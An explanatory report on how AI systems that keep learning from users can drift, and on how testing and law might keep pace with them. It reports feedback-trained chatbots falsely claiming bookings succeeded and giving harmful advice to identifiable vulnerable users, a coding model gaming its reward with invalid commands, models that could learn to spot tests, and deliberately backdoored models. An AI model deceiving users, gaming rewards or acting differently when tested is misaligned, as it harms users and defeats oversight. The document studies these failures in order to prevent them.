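| Cooperative | 1/2 | 0 |

A selfish move raises the learner's current reward by 1/2, whatever it did last time, but lowers its next reward by 1. A learner that is always selfish therefore gets −1/2 a step, while one that always cooperates gets 0, a difference of about 50 points over 100 steps.

The designers do not want the learners to cooperate in this version of the game, because cooperating stands for giving up some reward now to influence a learner's own future inputs. They set each learner to consider only its immediate reward, so a learner that works as intended does not cooperate.

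With ordinary training, the learners almost always acted selfishly. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer selection process that runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes the settings that control how fast each one learns. Many learners now cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent selection. The process ranked learners by their reward on the last step before each selection, when a steady cooperator earns 0 and a steadily selfish learner earns −1/2. It therefore copied the cooperators, although nobody had changed the reward or told any learner to look ahead.

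A learner can also develop this behaviour without any outer selection. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each move is worth, and set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. A learner that usually repeats its last move makes most of its selfish moves after selfish ones, when they earn a reward of −1/2, and most of its cooperative moves after cooperative ones, when they earn 0. It can therefore estimate that the two moves are worth about the same.

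A company could introduce outer selection without meaning to. Suppose it runs several versions of the booking assistant, keeps those with the best monthly ratings and builds the next versions from them. A version can raise its monthly average by driving away customers who give low ratings, so the company is also selecting for that behavior, even if every nightly update ignores later effects.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the game at every step. If a learner sacrifices reward, the benefit goes to whichever learner comes next, so the first learner gains no advantage over its rivals. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training in most tests, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every step.

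The remedy failed in a more complicated simulation of a news service. A small neural network predicted which type of article each reader would click on and chose the top article on the page. The simulation assumed that seeing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic, and that readers came back more often if the top article suited them. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained. With outer selection, the network's predictions became accurate sooner, but the readership and its interests also changed faster. Learners under outer selection changed their readers more than equally accurate ordinary learners once accuracy passed 60%, but less below that level, so only fairly capable learners exploited the incentive.

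Krueger and colleagues built the influence on readers into their simulation, so it does not show how easily real readers change. The simulation is better evidence that the choice of learning method can affect how much a system changes its audience, even when the score stays the same.

### Training a chatbot on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what language models learn from ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with ordinary safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its replies from 1 to 10. After each batch of conversations, they trained the model towards the best-rated sixteenth and away from the worst-rated sixteenth. They repeated this with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

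In one setting, users asked the model to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking tool always returned an error that users could not see, and users tended to give low ratings when the model admitted the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

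Anca Dragan, a co-author who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, gives a hypothetical example of the same problem in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). A user asks for a table at a full restaurant, and the model breaks into the reservation system and replaces somebody else's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up. Dragan is less worried that models will fail to understand what people want than that training will reward something else.

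In other settings, simulated users sought advice about drinking, gambling or theft, or asked about politics. When all of them rewarded agreement, the model learned to encourage self-destructive plans and endorse extreme political views. It told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets was a clever plan. These changes began within a few rounds of training and also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion weights.

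Williams and colleagues call most of this *feedback gaming*, because the model exploited what users already rewarded without changing their preferences. The advice setting came closer to self-caused data shift. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it had a good experience and tended to give higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, since harmful choices don't usually improve people's mood so reliably.

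### Harm that a spot check can miss

Most people who ask for help with an addiction probably don't want encouragement to continue. Williams and colleagues therefore ran the therapy conversations again with only 2% of users rewarding harmful advice. The model learned to give harmful advice to that 2% and behave properly with the others. The descriptions of the 2% hinted that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the model used these hints to identify them.

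A company that read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing nobody from this group and a 27% chance of seeing exactly one, which a reviewer might take for an isolated mistake. It would need to read 149 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the group were one user in 200, a sample of 100 would miss it 61% of the time.

Standard tests also failed to detect the problem. On public benchmarks of flattery and toxic language, the model trained with such users as 2% of the total scored the same as the original, probably because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful advice. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations.

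Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before the model trained on them. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model replaced its lies with subtler attempts to discourage people from booking. GPT-4o-mini let many of these through, although it had access to the booking errors and its instructions described hiding them as deceptive. Kumar and Garrabrant had feared this kind of selection for unnoticed faults.

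A model can learn to game feedback without planning to deceive. When Williams and colleagues asked the trained model to reason in writing before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning, but caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

The main weakness of the study is that no real person took part. One language model wrote the users' backgrounds and others supplied the ratings, so the hints about vulnerability may have been easier to recognise than those in real conversations. A follow-up experiment, in which half the users rewarded harm, varied the hints:

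- When the only difference was that one group liked red and the other blue, the model learned to use the colour, and did so faster than it had learned to use descriptions of gullibility.
- When the opening messages gave little away, the model struggled to tell the groups apart from one message but had no trouble after two.
- When the two groups' opening messages were identical, the model had to rely on later replies. It gave harmful responses to 75% of the users who rewarded them and to 20% of those who did not.

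The model therefore didn't need explicit labels to target the group, but when the clues were weak it also harmed people outside it. The red-and-blue result is more worrying for testers, who have no reason to check whether a favourite colour changes the advice.

A later study using the same kinds of simulated user, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), found that safety training can increase or reduce harmful misalignment, depending on the environment's design. Simulated users who wanted encouragement gave lower ratings to replies that hedged or changed the subject, and higher ratings to replies that asked them questions. On political questions, ratings depended mostly on how well a reply matched the user's beliefs, and refusals and expressions of caution lowered them. The result therefore depends strongly on how researchers write the simulated users,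 and neither study measures how often real users reward harmful replies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described what happened when an update to GPT-4o gave users' ratings more influence. The company released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025 in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

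OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and did not report testing the changes separately for this effect. The accounts are evidence that the ratings contributed to the problem, but they don't show how much.

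The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released it anyway. The company had trained the model partly on users' approval and then relied on users' approval to judge the result, which is a poor way to detect a model that has become too eager to please.

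GPT-4o was trained, tested and released in the usual way, so the case supports the view that what a system learns can matter more than when it learns it. It is weaker evidence that the model learned to steer people, because OpenAI described a general habit of agreeing, which requires no knowledge of individuals, and did not measure whether the model changed its users or treated vulnerable ones differently. OpenAI found that stored memories made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that they did so broadly.

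*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes why another chatbot team found ratings a poor training target. The team predicted whether users of its commercial model would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. Users often gave no rating when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question but rated the final answer, so training on ratings favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to rate at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, which rewarded flattery. Approval rates differed between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images, so a predictor could do well just by recognising the use. After a failed experiment, the team stopped training directly on these signals and used them only to help rank candidate replies.

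### What Cursor's coding model learned

Cursor went further than OpenAI by rapidly retraining its Composer coding model on live use. In a controlled comparison, Jackson and colleagues found that edits by the retrained version of Composer 1.5 stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also learned two shortcuts.

The first involved tools, such as the commands that let Composer read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. If a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and the model succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time, trying scores −0.6 on average, while an invalid command avoids any penalty. This is a simple case of a system affecting its own training data, since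 each invalid command removed a likely failure from the next update. Cursor fixed it by counting invalid commands as failures.

The second shortcut was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the score depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Cursor wanted Composer to ask questions when a request was ambiguous, but the scoring formula never penalised asking too many, and the share of replies that included an edit fell steeply. Staff noticed the decline while monitoring the system and changed the formula.

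Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulated training, because real users want their work done and will complain. They treat each shortcut as a bug report. The record partly supports them, since they found and corrected both shortcuts, and neither involved misleading a programmer. But they credit the company's monitoring with catching the second one, and complaints work only when users can see what went wrong, as programmers can when code won't run. Someone who likes the bad advice they received has no reason to complain.

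In another of Dragan's hypothetical examples, people give a coding model good feedback when its changes go into use, and it learns to write changes that pass the tests but contain subtle problems. The Composer measures would be vulnerable to this too, because an edit can survive in a codebase for months before anyone finds the flaw. Cursor plans to learn from longer tasks, where users judge a complete result, which may make the signal harder to game. It also plans to tailor the model to particular organisations, which would teach the model more about particular groups of people.

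### How much does knowing the individual add?

Learning about users over months would be an especially dangerous form of continued learning if detailed knowledge of individuals made AI systems much more persuasive. The largest experiments suggest that such knowledge has only a small effect on persuasion, on average. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 19 language models and 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between people whom a model tried to persuade and a comparison group.

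| Change to the system | Effect without it (points) | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| Choosing replies with a model that predicts belief change, in openly available models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| The same method in leading commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |

The personal information included participants' original opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions nine further details such as age, gender and party. Hackenburg and colleagues added it to the model's instructions, to its training examples or to the method that chose its replies. None of these approaches raised the effect by more than one point.

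The second row of the table is more relevant to learning from reactions. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a listener's belief. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This method made openly available models about a third more persuasive, and made a model with eight billion weights at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A general model of how people react helped much more than facts about a particular listener. The method also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, though nobody had asked the persuading model to make false claims.

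The most persuasive systems made the most factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. The inaccuracy was probably a side effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not persuade people significantly better. Telling the model to use well-known psychological techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive.

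Other research on personalisation has mixed results. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given demographic details, was more persuasive than a human opponent in about two-thirds of debates. But *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that other large studies found personalised messages did little better than a good generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for charity raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so personalising from a faulty model of a person can be worse than not personalising.

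There are two reasons not to apply these results directly to the booking assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models a short list of facts, while an assistant could learn from months of conversations what a customer responds to. Winning a high rating is also a different task from changing a political opinion. In experiments described in *Sensed but Not Told*, a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how much they gave to charity.

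The small average effect can also fit with the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. Personal information is useful only if people respond differently to the same message. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that such differences are small for political arguments, but they were large in the simulated therapy conversations. Suppose 98% of users rate honest advice 8 and harmful encouragement 2, while the other 2% rate honest advice 3 and harmful encouragement 9. A model that gives everyone honest advice averages 7.90. If it can identify the 2% and give them harmful encouragement instead, its average rises only to 8.02. A study of average ratings would find almost no benefit from personalisation, although every member of the small group had received harmful advice.

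### What social media feeds do to their users

Social media feeds have learned from people's reactions for years, choosing posts largely by predicting clicks, views and other engagement. If learning from reactions reliably changed people's opinions, these feeds would be a likely place to see it. The evidence from field experiments is mixed, and most of the effects are small.

In experiments around the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta changed Facebook and Instagram feeds by showing posts in chronological order, removing reshared posts or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on political attitudes. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) likewise found little effect in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube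 that recommended more partisan videos.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the Meta results. For seven weeks in 2023, the researchers assigned 4,965 American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, a small shift. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Neither change affected party loyalty or *affective polarisation*, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one.

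The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people who switched to it began following more conservative activists. Among those who shared their account names, 11.7% of the people who switched followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. People who followed these accounts would keep seeing their posts even if they turned the algorithm off. This is a self-caused data shift in a real product, because the feed changed whom people followed and so what later feeds would contain. Restoring an earlier version of a learning system may therefore not undo the changes in its users.

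Gauthier and colleagues measured the effects of switching on the algorithm in about 1,200 people who had originally avoided it and who may differ from typical users. They also studied the feed as a finished product, so they cannot show whether it promoted conservative posts because it had learned that these kept people engaged or for some other reason.

Two experiments show that changing a feed can also reduce polarisation. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* describes a ten-day study in which researchers showed just over 1,200 users more or fewer posts expressing partisan hostility. Users' feelings about the other party changed by an amount that had previously taken at least three years. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. On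 average, these narrowed the gap in feelings between the parties by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, roughly the amount it has recently grown in two and a half years in the United States.

The alternative rankings cut daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but raised use of X by 0.32 minutes. If a less hostile feed can hold attention about as well, a system rewarded for attention has less incentive to make people hostile. However, none of the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested was learning to maximise engagement.

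*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer to that situation. The rankings in its controlled experiment kept updating in response to participants' behaviour, as the booking assistant does in response to its ratings. Rankings that combined personalisation with a reward for engagement increased polarisation and the reading of extreme content compared with a neutral ranking. The experiment introduced both features together, so it cannot separate their effects.

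## Can testing and rules keep pace with a system that changes?

A feed or chatbot that keeps adjusting to its users is hard to check, because the version that testers examined may no longer exist when they publish their findings. Testers and regulators have mostly dealt with products that stay the same between releases. They can test more often, try to predict how a system will change, or restrict the changes a company may make without a new review.

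### How a test result goes out of date

A test result describes one combination of weights and stored notes. If the system is frozen, the result holds until the next release, though it may be incomplete, as OpenAI learned from its GPT-4o update. When a system learns in use, even a complete and accurate result can become wrong.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines this happening to a coding assistant. Testers find at release that it gives attackers little help. Security researchers then spend six months discussing software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and by the end it has learned much more about breaking into computers.

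The same assistant might also refuse less often. Programmers push back when it declines a request, and most of them only want to get their work done. Suppose 98 of every 100 people who insist are honest. Training on user satisfaction would reward the assistant for giving way to all 100, because the ratings don't capture the harm the other two do afterwards. Once the assistant has learned to give way, anyone can get past a refusal by claiming to be a professional.

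The assistant might also learn to recognise tests. Testers tend to write formally and to probe one subject systematically, so it could learn to be more careful in such conversations than in others. New tests would detect a gain in ability or a drop in refusals, but they would miss this difference. Frequent testing could even widen it, because the assistant would learn from the test conversations too. A company can reduce that danger by switching learning off during tests and keeping the transcripts out of the training data.

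How long a test result stays valid depends on how much the system learns and from what. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested several safety-trained models before and after training them further on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. Attempts to trick the models into answering harmful requests succeeded about 2% of the time before the extra training and 20% to 60% of the time after it, depending on the model. A booking assistant that learns from star ratings and has 10,000 conversations a day would reach 60,000 conversations in six days, though it would probably learn less from each rating than a model learns from direct training on text.

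### What one harmless update can reveal

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no amount of questioning can guarantee a system that tests well will stay good through small, harmless updates. Two networks can give identical answers to every question and still respond very differently to the same training.

A network with only two weights is enough to show why. It multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second. Training compares the output with the right answer and changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the output, which depends on the size of the other weight. Suppose two such networks each take one training step of the same size on one example, where the input is 1 and the right answer is 2.

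| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before the step | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Output for an input of 1, before | 1 | 1 |
| Weights after the step | 1.1 and 1.1 | 10.01 and 1.1 |
| Output for an input of 1, after | 1.21 | 11.01 |

Before the step, both networks return any input unchanged, so a tester who sees only their outputs cannot tell them apart. The step moves network A slightly towards the right answer and network B far past it.

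Large networks have far more of this freedom. Bakman and colleagues multiply one layer of weights by a grid of numbers and the next layer by its inverse, which leaves every output unchanged. They choose the grid so that a single training step makes the network produce a forbidden answer. They prove that such a grid exists for essentially any forbidden answer and any training data, even harmless data. The number of forbidden answers they can hide in a network this way grows in proportion to its spare weights.

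To see whether something similar is possible in real language models, they used a different method on Llama 3.2, with three billion weights, and Mistral, with seven billion. They trained each model to behave well as it stood but badly after one more training step on 32 ordinary examples of following instructions. They did this separately for refusing harmful requests, answering honestly, and withholding facts about invented authors that the model was supposed to have forgotten. The table shows the results for Llama.

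| Measure | Ordinary model, before → after one step | Rigged model, before → after one step | Rigged model, after one step on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to harmful requests | 97.5% → 97.3% | 95.4% → 8.5% | 92.3% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 58.8% → 58.2% | 54.9% → 6.2% | 54.9% |
| Score on the "forgotten" facts | 0% → 0% | 0% → 100% | 0% |

Before the update, the rigged models passed the tests about as well as the ordinary ones did. Different examples from the same collection also set off the bad behaviour, and a second collection of general instructions did so in most cases, but school mathematics hardly did. When Bakman and colleagues made the training step ten times smaller, they could no longer build a model that behaved well before the update and badly after it.

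This is less relevant to ordinary models than the proof might suggest, because somebody with full control of the training had to build the fault on purpose, and the ordinary models in the same experiment barely changed. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that such faults commonly arise by themselves. They think milder versions might, in which a model goes wrong after many harmless updates, and the chemistry experiment looks like a case of that.

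The danger is more direct for a company that downloads a model from an untrusted source and then lets it learn from customers. Testing the downloaded version would not protect the company. But the result does not undermine tests run after an update. A test after the single step would have caught these rigged models, because by then they answered most harmful requests.

### Testing the path instead of the starting point

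Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that testing a system after every change would be ideal, but they consider it infeasible when many copies each learn from a different user. They propose studying the paths a system can take by running copies of it through long simulated histories before release. The inputs could come from a script, simulated users who react to what the system does, or the system's own choices, such as which tool to try next. Evaluators would periodically pause the learning and run ordinary tests.

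For the booking assistant, this might mean running 500 copies through six simulated months of customers and testing each copy every simulated week. The 13,000 sets of results would show how often ordinary use leads a copy to stop warning customers about tight connections, and how much effort a hostile customer needs to make it stop.

The same records could train a *predictive monitor*, a program that forecasts how the system will behave from its current state and upcoming inputs. After release, the monitor might warn that the current series of customers is likely to weaken the assistant's refusals within a month, while the company can still act. Researchers have built a small version for learning within a session, which predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates in the conversation.

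Realistic histories are difficult to make. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that evaluators can fill a memory store with invented notes, but the notes a system builds up over months of work contain long chains of cause and effect that are much harder to imitate. Testing with large stores also costs more.

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two deeper obstacles. One is that tiny differences may grow, as they do in the weather. Suppose the difference between a simulated copy and the real assistant starts at one millionth and doubles every week. After 20 weeks it has grown about a millionfold, and the copy is useless for forecasting what the assistant will do. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten weeks.

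The other obstacle is that a system may settle into any of several end states, depending on which one its history brings it near. The chatty assistant that drives away customers who prefer blunt answers may become chattier still. An identical copy whose first customers prefer blunt answers may instead become extremely blunt. Simulations that all begin with similar customers would show only one of these outcomes.

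Rare outcomes are easy to miss even when the simulations are varied. If one history in 1,000 ends badly, there is a 61% chance that all 500 simulated copies turn out well. Evaluators would need 2,995 copies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad case. At that rate, a product with a million separately learning copies would have about 1,000 bad ones in use. No number of good runs can prove that the problem is absent, and an attacker can search for the rare path deliberately.

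They propose building systems that avoid these obstacles. One option is a *contractive* update rule, which brings copies with different histories closer together. If each update halved the difference between two copies, less than a thousandth of it would remain after ten updates. The copies would presumably also lose some of what they learned about their own users. Developers could also limit a system's learning to the period for which forecasts are reliable, or install circuit breakers that pause or reverse the learning when a monitor can no longer track the system.

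Pacchiardi and colleagues also respond to the objection that existing safeguards are enough. They argue that attacking and retraining a model before release to explore what it could become ignores information about how people will actually use it. Developers tune output filters to the released version, so the filters may miss new kinds of misbehaviour or catch them too late. Engineers who work with narrow learning systems do test after each step, but they have only a short list of tasks to test.

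*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends this approach, but it is least convincing on the objection that no general-purpose learning system can avoid the two obstacles. It replies that only experiments can settle this, and that evaluators should start with today's note-keeping products. That is reasonable, but it leaves open what to do if the experiments go badly, when market pressure would favour releasing the systems anyway. The full scheme has not yet been built, and the paper leaves undecided whether evaluators can get round the obstacles.

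### A new version every five hours

Testers may have little time to evaluate a model before it changes. At its fastest, Cursor released a retrained version of its Composer model every five hours. At that rate, an outside institute that needed two weeks for a thorough test would report on a version about 67 releases old.

Running more tests does not solve the problem. If the institute tested every version for two weeks, it would have about 67 tests in progress at any time, and each result would still arrive 67 releases late. If it ran one test at a time, the newest version with a finished test would be up to four weeks, or about 134 releases, out of date.

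The company could instead hold back each version until its test was complete, but that would damage the method. Jackson and colleagues explain that the reactions they train on should come from the version they are adjusting, or one nearly the same. Older data makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. With a two-week wait, every update would rely on reactions to a model 67 versions old.

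Cursor runs automatic tests within the five hours, including its own coding benchmark, and releases the new version if it has not become noticeably worse. Such tests suit faults that testers have anticipated, but it was monitoring of live use that revealed that Composer had learned to overuse clarifying questions. A workable approach would be to run quick tests on every version and thorough ones every few weeks, with a rule that no version may differ too much from the last one that passed a thorough test.

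### Limits on drift

Such a rule needs a way to measure distance. *RADE* (2026) suggests giving two successive versions the same set of requests and counting how often the outcome differs, where an outcome is, for example, answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. If 12 of 1,000 requests have different outcomes, the drift is 1.2%. The measure takes little work and shows testers which requests to inspect. It cannot detect a change in the content of an answer, so an assistant that still answers every question about Frankfurt but no longer mentions the tight connection would show zero drift.

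Random variation complicates any such comparison. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a study in which a model's rate of bad answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. If the study used 1,000 answers from each version, the number of bad answers rose from four to nine, and two samples from an unchanged model would differ by at least that much about one time in five. A *null test* addresses this by comparing two samples from the same model to show how much apparent drift is noise.

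A simple cap on how many decisions an update may change would also block useful updates. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) trained a model to follow a new policy that covered 8.9% of its questions. The update changed 23.7% of the model's decisions on those questions, or 2.1% of all its decisions, so a 2% cap would have blocked it even if no other decisions had changed.

Under one proposal, a developer states before training which kinds of question an update will affect, and publishes a digital fingerprint of the statement so that nobody can rewrite it later. After the update, an auditor runs the old and new versions on the same traffic and counts the decisions that changed outside the stated area. The auditor does not need to know the right answers, because the audit only compares the two versions.

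Ordinary updates did badly on this test. When Usama and Qadir used low-rank adaptation to train models on a narrow subject or policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the stated area. Standard accuracy scores could hide the changes outside it. One medical update raised accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 points while changing 9.9% of the decisions there.

Usama and Qadir's remedy is to also train the new version, during the update, to reproduce the old version's decisions on unrelated questions in the format that users see. With this training, several kinds of update passed an audit that allowed at most 5% of decisions outside the stated area to change. The audit needed only a few hundred to a few thousand questions. One of two models lost part of its small gain in medicine.

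The method has two limits that matter for a learning assistant. First, the changes allowed in each version add up, so 67 versions that may each change 5% of unrelated decisions could in the worst case change all of them. Second, the method works only for outputs that resemble decisions, such as multiple-choice answers. In open conversation, no update passed the test, and even an unchanged model gave a substantially different reply 11% to 21% of the time just because the computer grouped its requests differently. An auditor could therefore check which refunds the booking assistant approves, but could not certify what it says to customers.

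### Protected parts, logs and rollback

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests keeping a system's safety behaviour in stable components, separate from those that learn. Developers could then protect the stable components instead of measuring change everywhere. Current networks have no such division, because the same weights store both the safety behaviour and what the system learns.

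*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compares several partial substitutes on a Qwen2.5 model trained on a series of tasks. The figures are the success rates of attacks on the model's safeguards, averaged over the stages of training.

| Method | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7% |
| Training on a random selection of the examples | 31.1% |
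| Penalty for departing from the earlier model's outputs | 33.5% |
| Separate sets of added weights for each task, kept from overlapping | 16.5% |
| Leaving out the examples that would change the model most | 10.2% |

Protecting the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks did not preserve safety either, which suggests that refusals depend on different weights from those important for ability. Penalizing departures from earlier outputs helped little here, although a similar penalty worked well for Usama and Qadir. They found that the choice of text matters, since a penalty on generic text failed in their experiments too.

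If researchers knew which internal features produce refusals, they could check after every update whether those features were still present. The Initiative compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected while its engine rebuilds itself. Such a check might also warn researchers before the system's behaviour changes. But current methods for examining networks describe a network at one moment, and researchers do not yet have mature ways to track a feature through thousands of updates.

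Logs and rollback help people find and reverse harmful learning, though they do not prevent it. *Context Scaling* (2026) recommends keeping numbered versions of both the stored notes and the weights, and recording which note, tool result or update preceded each harmful decision. A company could then undo a bad note without losing a good update. But rollback cannot start until somebody notices the fault. If a company releases a new version every five hours and takes two weeks to spot a problem, it must choose between discarding what the system learned over 67 versions and trying to repair the current one.

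### Renewing good behaviour before each release

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests doing some character training every day. Nobody has reported trying this on a product, and Cursor's account of its method does not mention it.

The chemistry experiment is the best reason to expect that something like it could work. When the experimenters mixed 3,000 examples from the models' original safety training into the 60,000 chemistry examples, the share of attacks that succeeded fell back to about 2%. The models' scores on tests of their values also largely recovered.

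That experiment trained models on written examples, whereas Cursor uses reinforcement learning, for which the evidence is less encouraging. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) says it is unclear whether the results of character training survive further reinforcement learning. It cites one study in which some effects of earlier training on good values faded as the model learned new skills, and another in which a small share of conflicting examples erased such effects.

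Tests can also become less reliable with repeated use. Westover and Khandelwal argue in a post for Redwood Research that developers may be able to use any set of safety measures for only a limited amount of selection. They compare this to training a model against a fixed automatic judge, which ends with the model filling its replies with high-scoring words such as "wedding" and "family". A company that corrected its assistant every day until it passed the same character test would, over a year, favour versions whose faults the test does not cover. It would need to change the test regularly and keep some questions for occasional use.

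### What the law says about systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act (2024) allows for learning systems in its definition of AI, which says that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Its strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which either are part of products that EU safety law already regulates or could significantly affect people's health, safety or rights. The maker must show that such a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, a step called a conformity assessment. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs another assessment.

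If every change required a new assessment, a system that learned daily might need one every day. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 128* (2024), changes that result from continued learning do not count as a substantial modification, and so do not require a new assessment, if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to guard against biased outputs feeding back into later inputs, a form of data shift that the system itself causes.

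These duties do not apply yet. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, they begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. When CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* appeared in June 2026, the Commission was still working on guidelines about what counts as a substantial modification.

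The United States has a similar arrangement for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA accepts it, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again for each one. For example, the maker of a program that looks for tumours in scans might plan to retrain it for new scanners, provided it still finds at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed set of images.

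Both rules make companies think about changes in advance and spare regulators from reviewing every update. They work best when a product has one job and a clear measure of success. They also depend on evidence that an update changed only what the plan allowed, and Usama and Qadir knew of no earlier method that could provide such evidence for language models. Their own method covers decisions but not conversation. Few companies could write a plan for a general assistant that listed everything it might learn from millions of people, and a plan that allowed any improvement in helpfulness would rule out almost no changes.

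General-purpose models come under different rules. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, note that the EU's Code of Practice for these models expects developers to keep monitoring them after release. They warn that a safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour, through deliberate attacks or by accidentally losing its safety training. They think monitoring could help, but that much depends on how continued learning works in practice.

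In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Georgetown University law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) explains why existing laws would fit such models badly. The EU's rules and a recent Californian law, SB 53, single out some models by the computing power used to train them. If models grow more capable in use, that figure becomes a poor guide to what they can do. Some scholars would rather regulate a company's general conduct than its individual models, but this approach would also be weaker if the important changes happen after the model has left the company.

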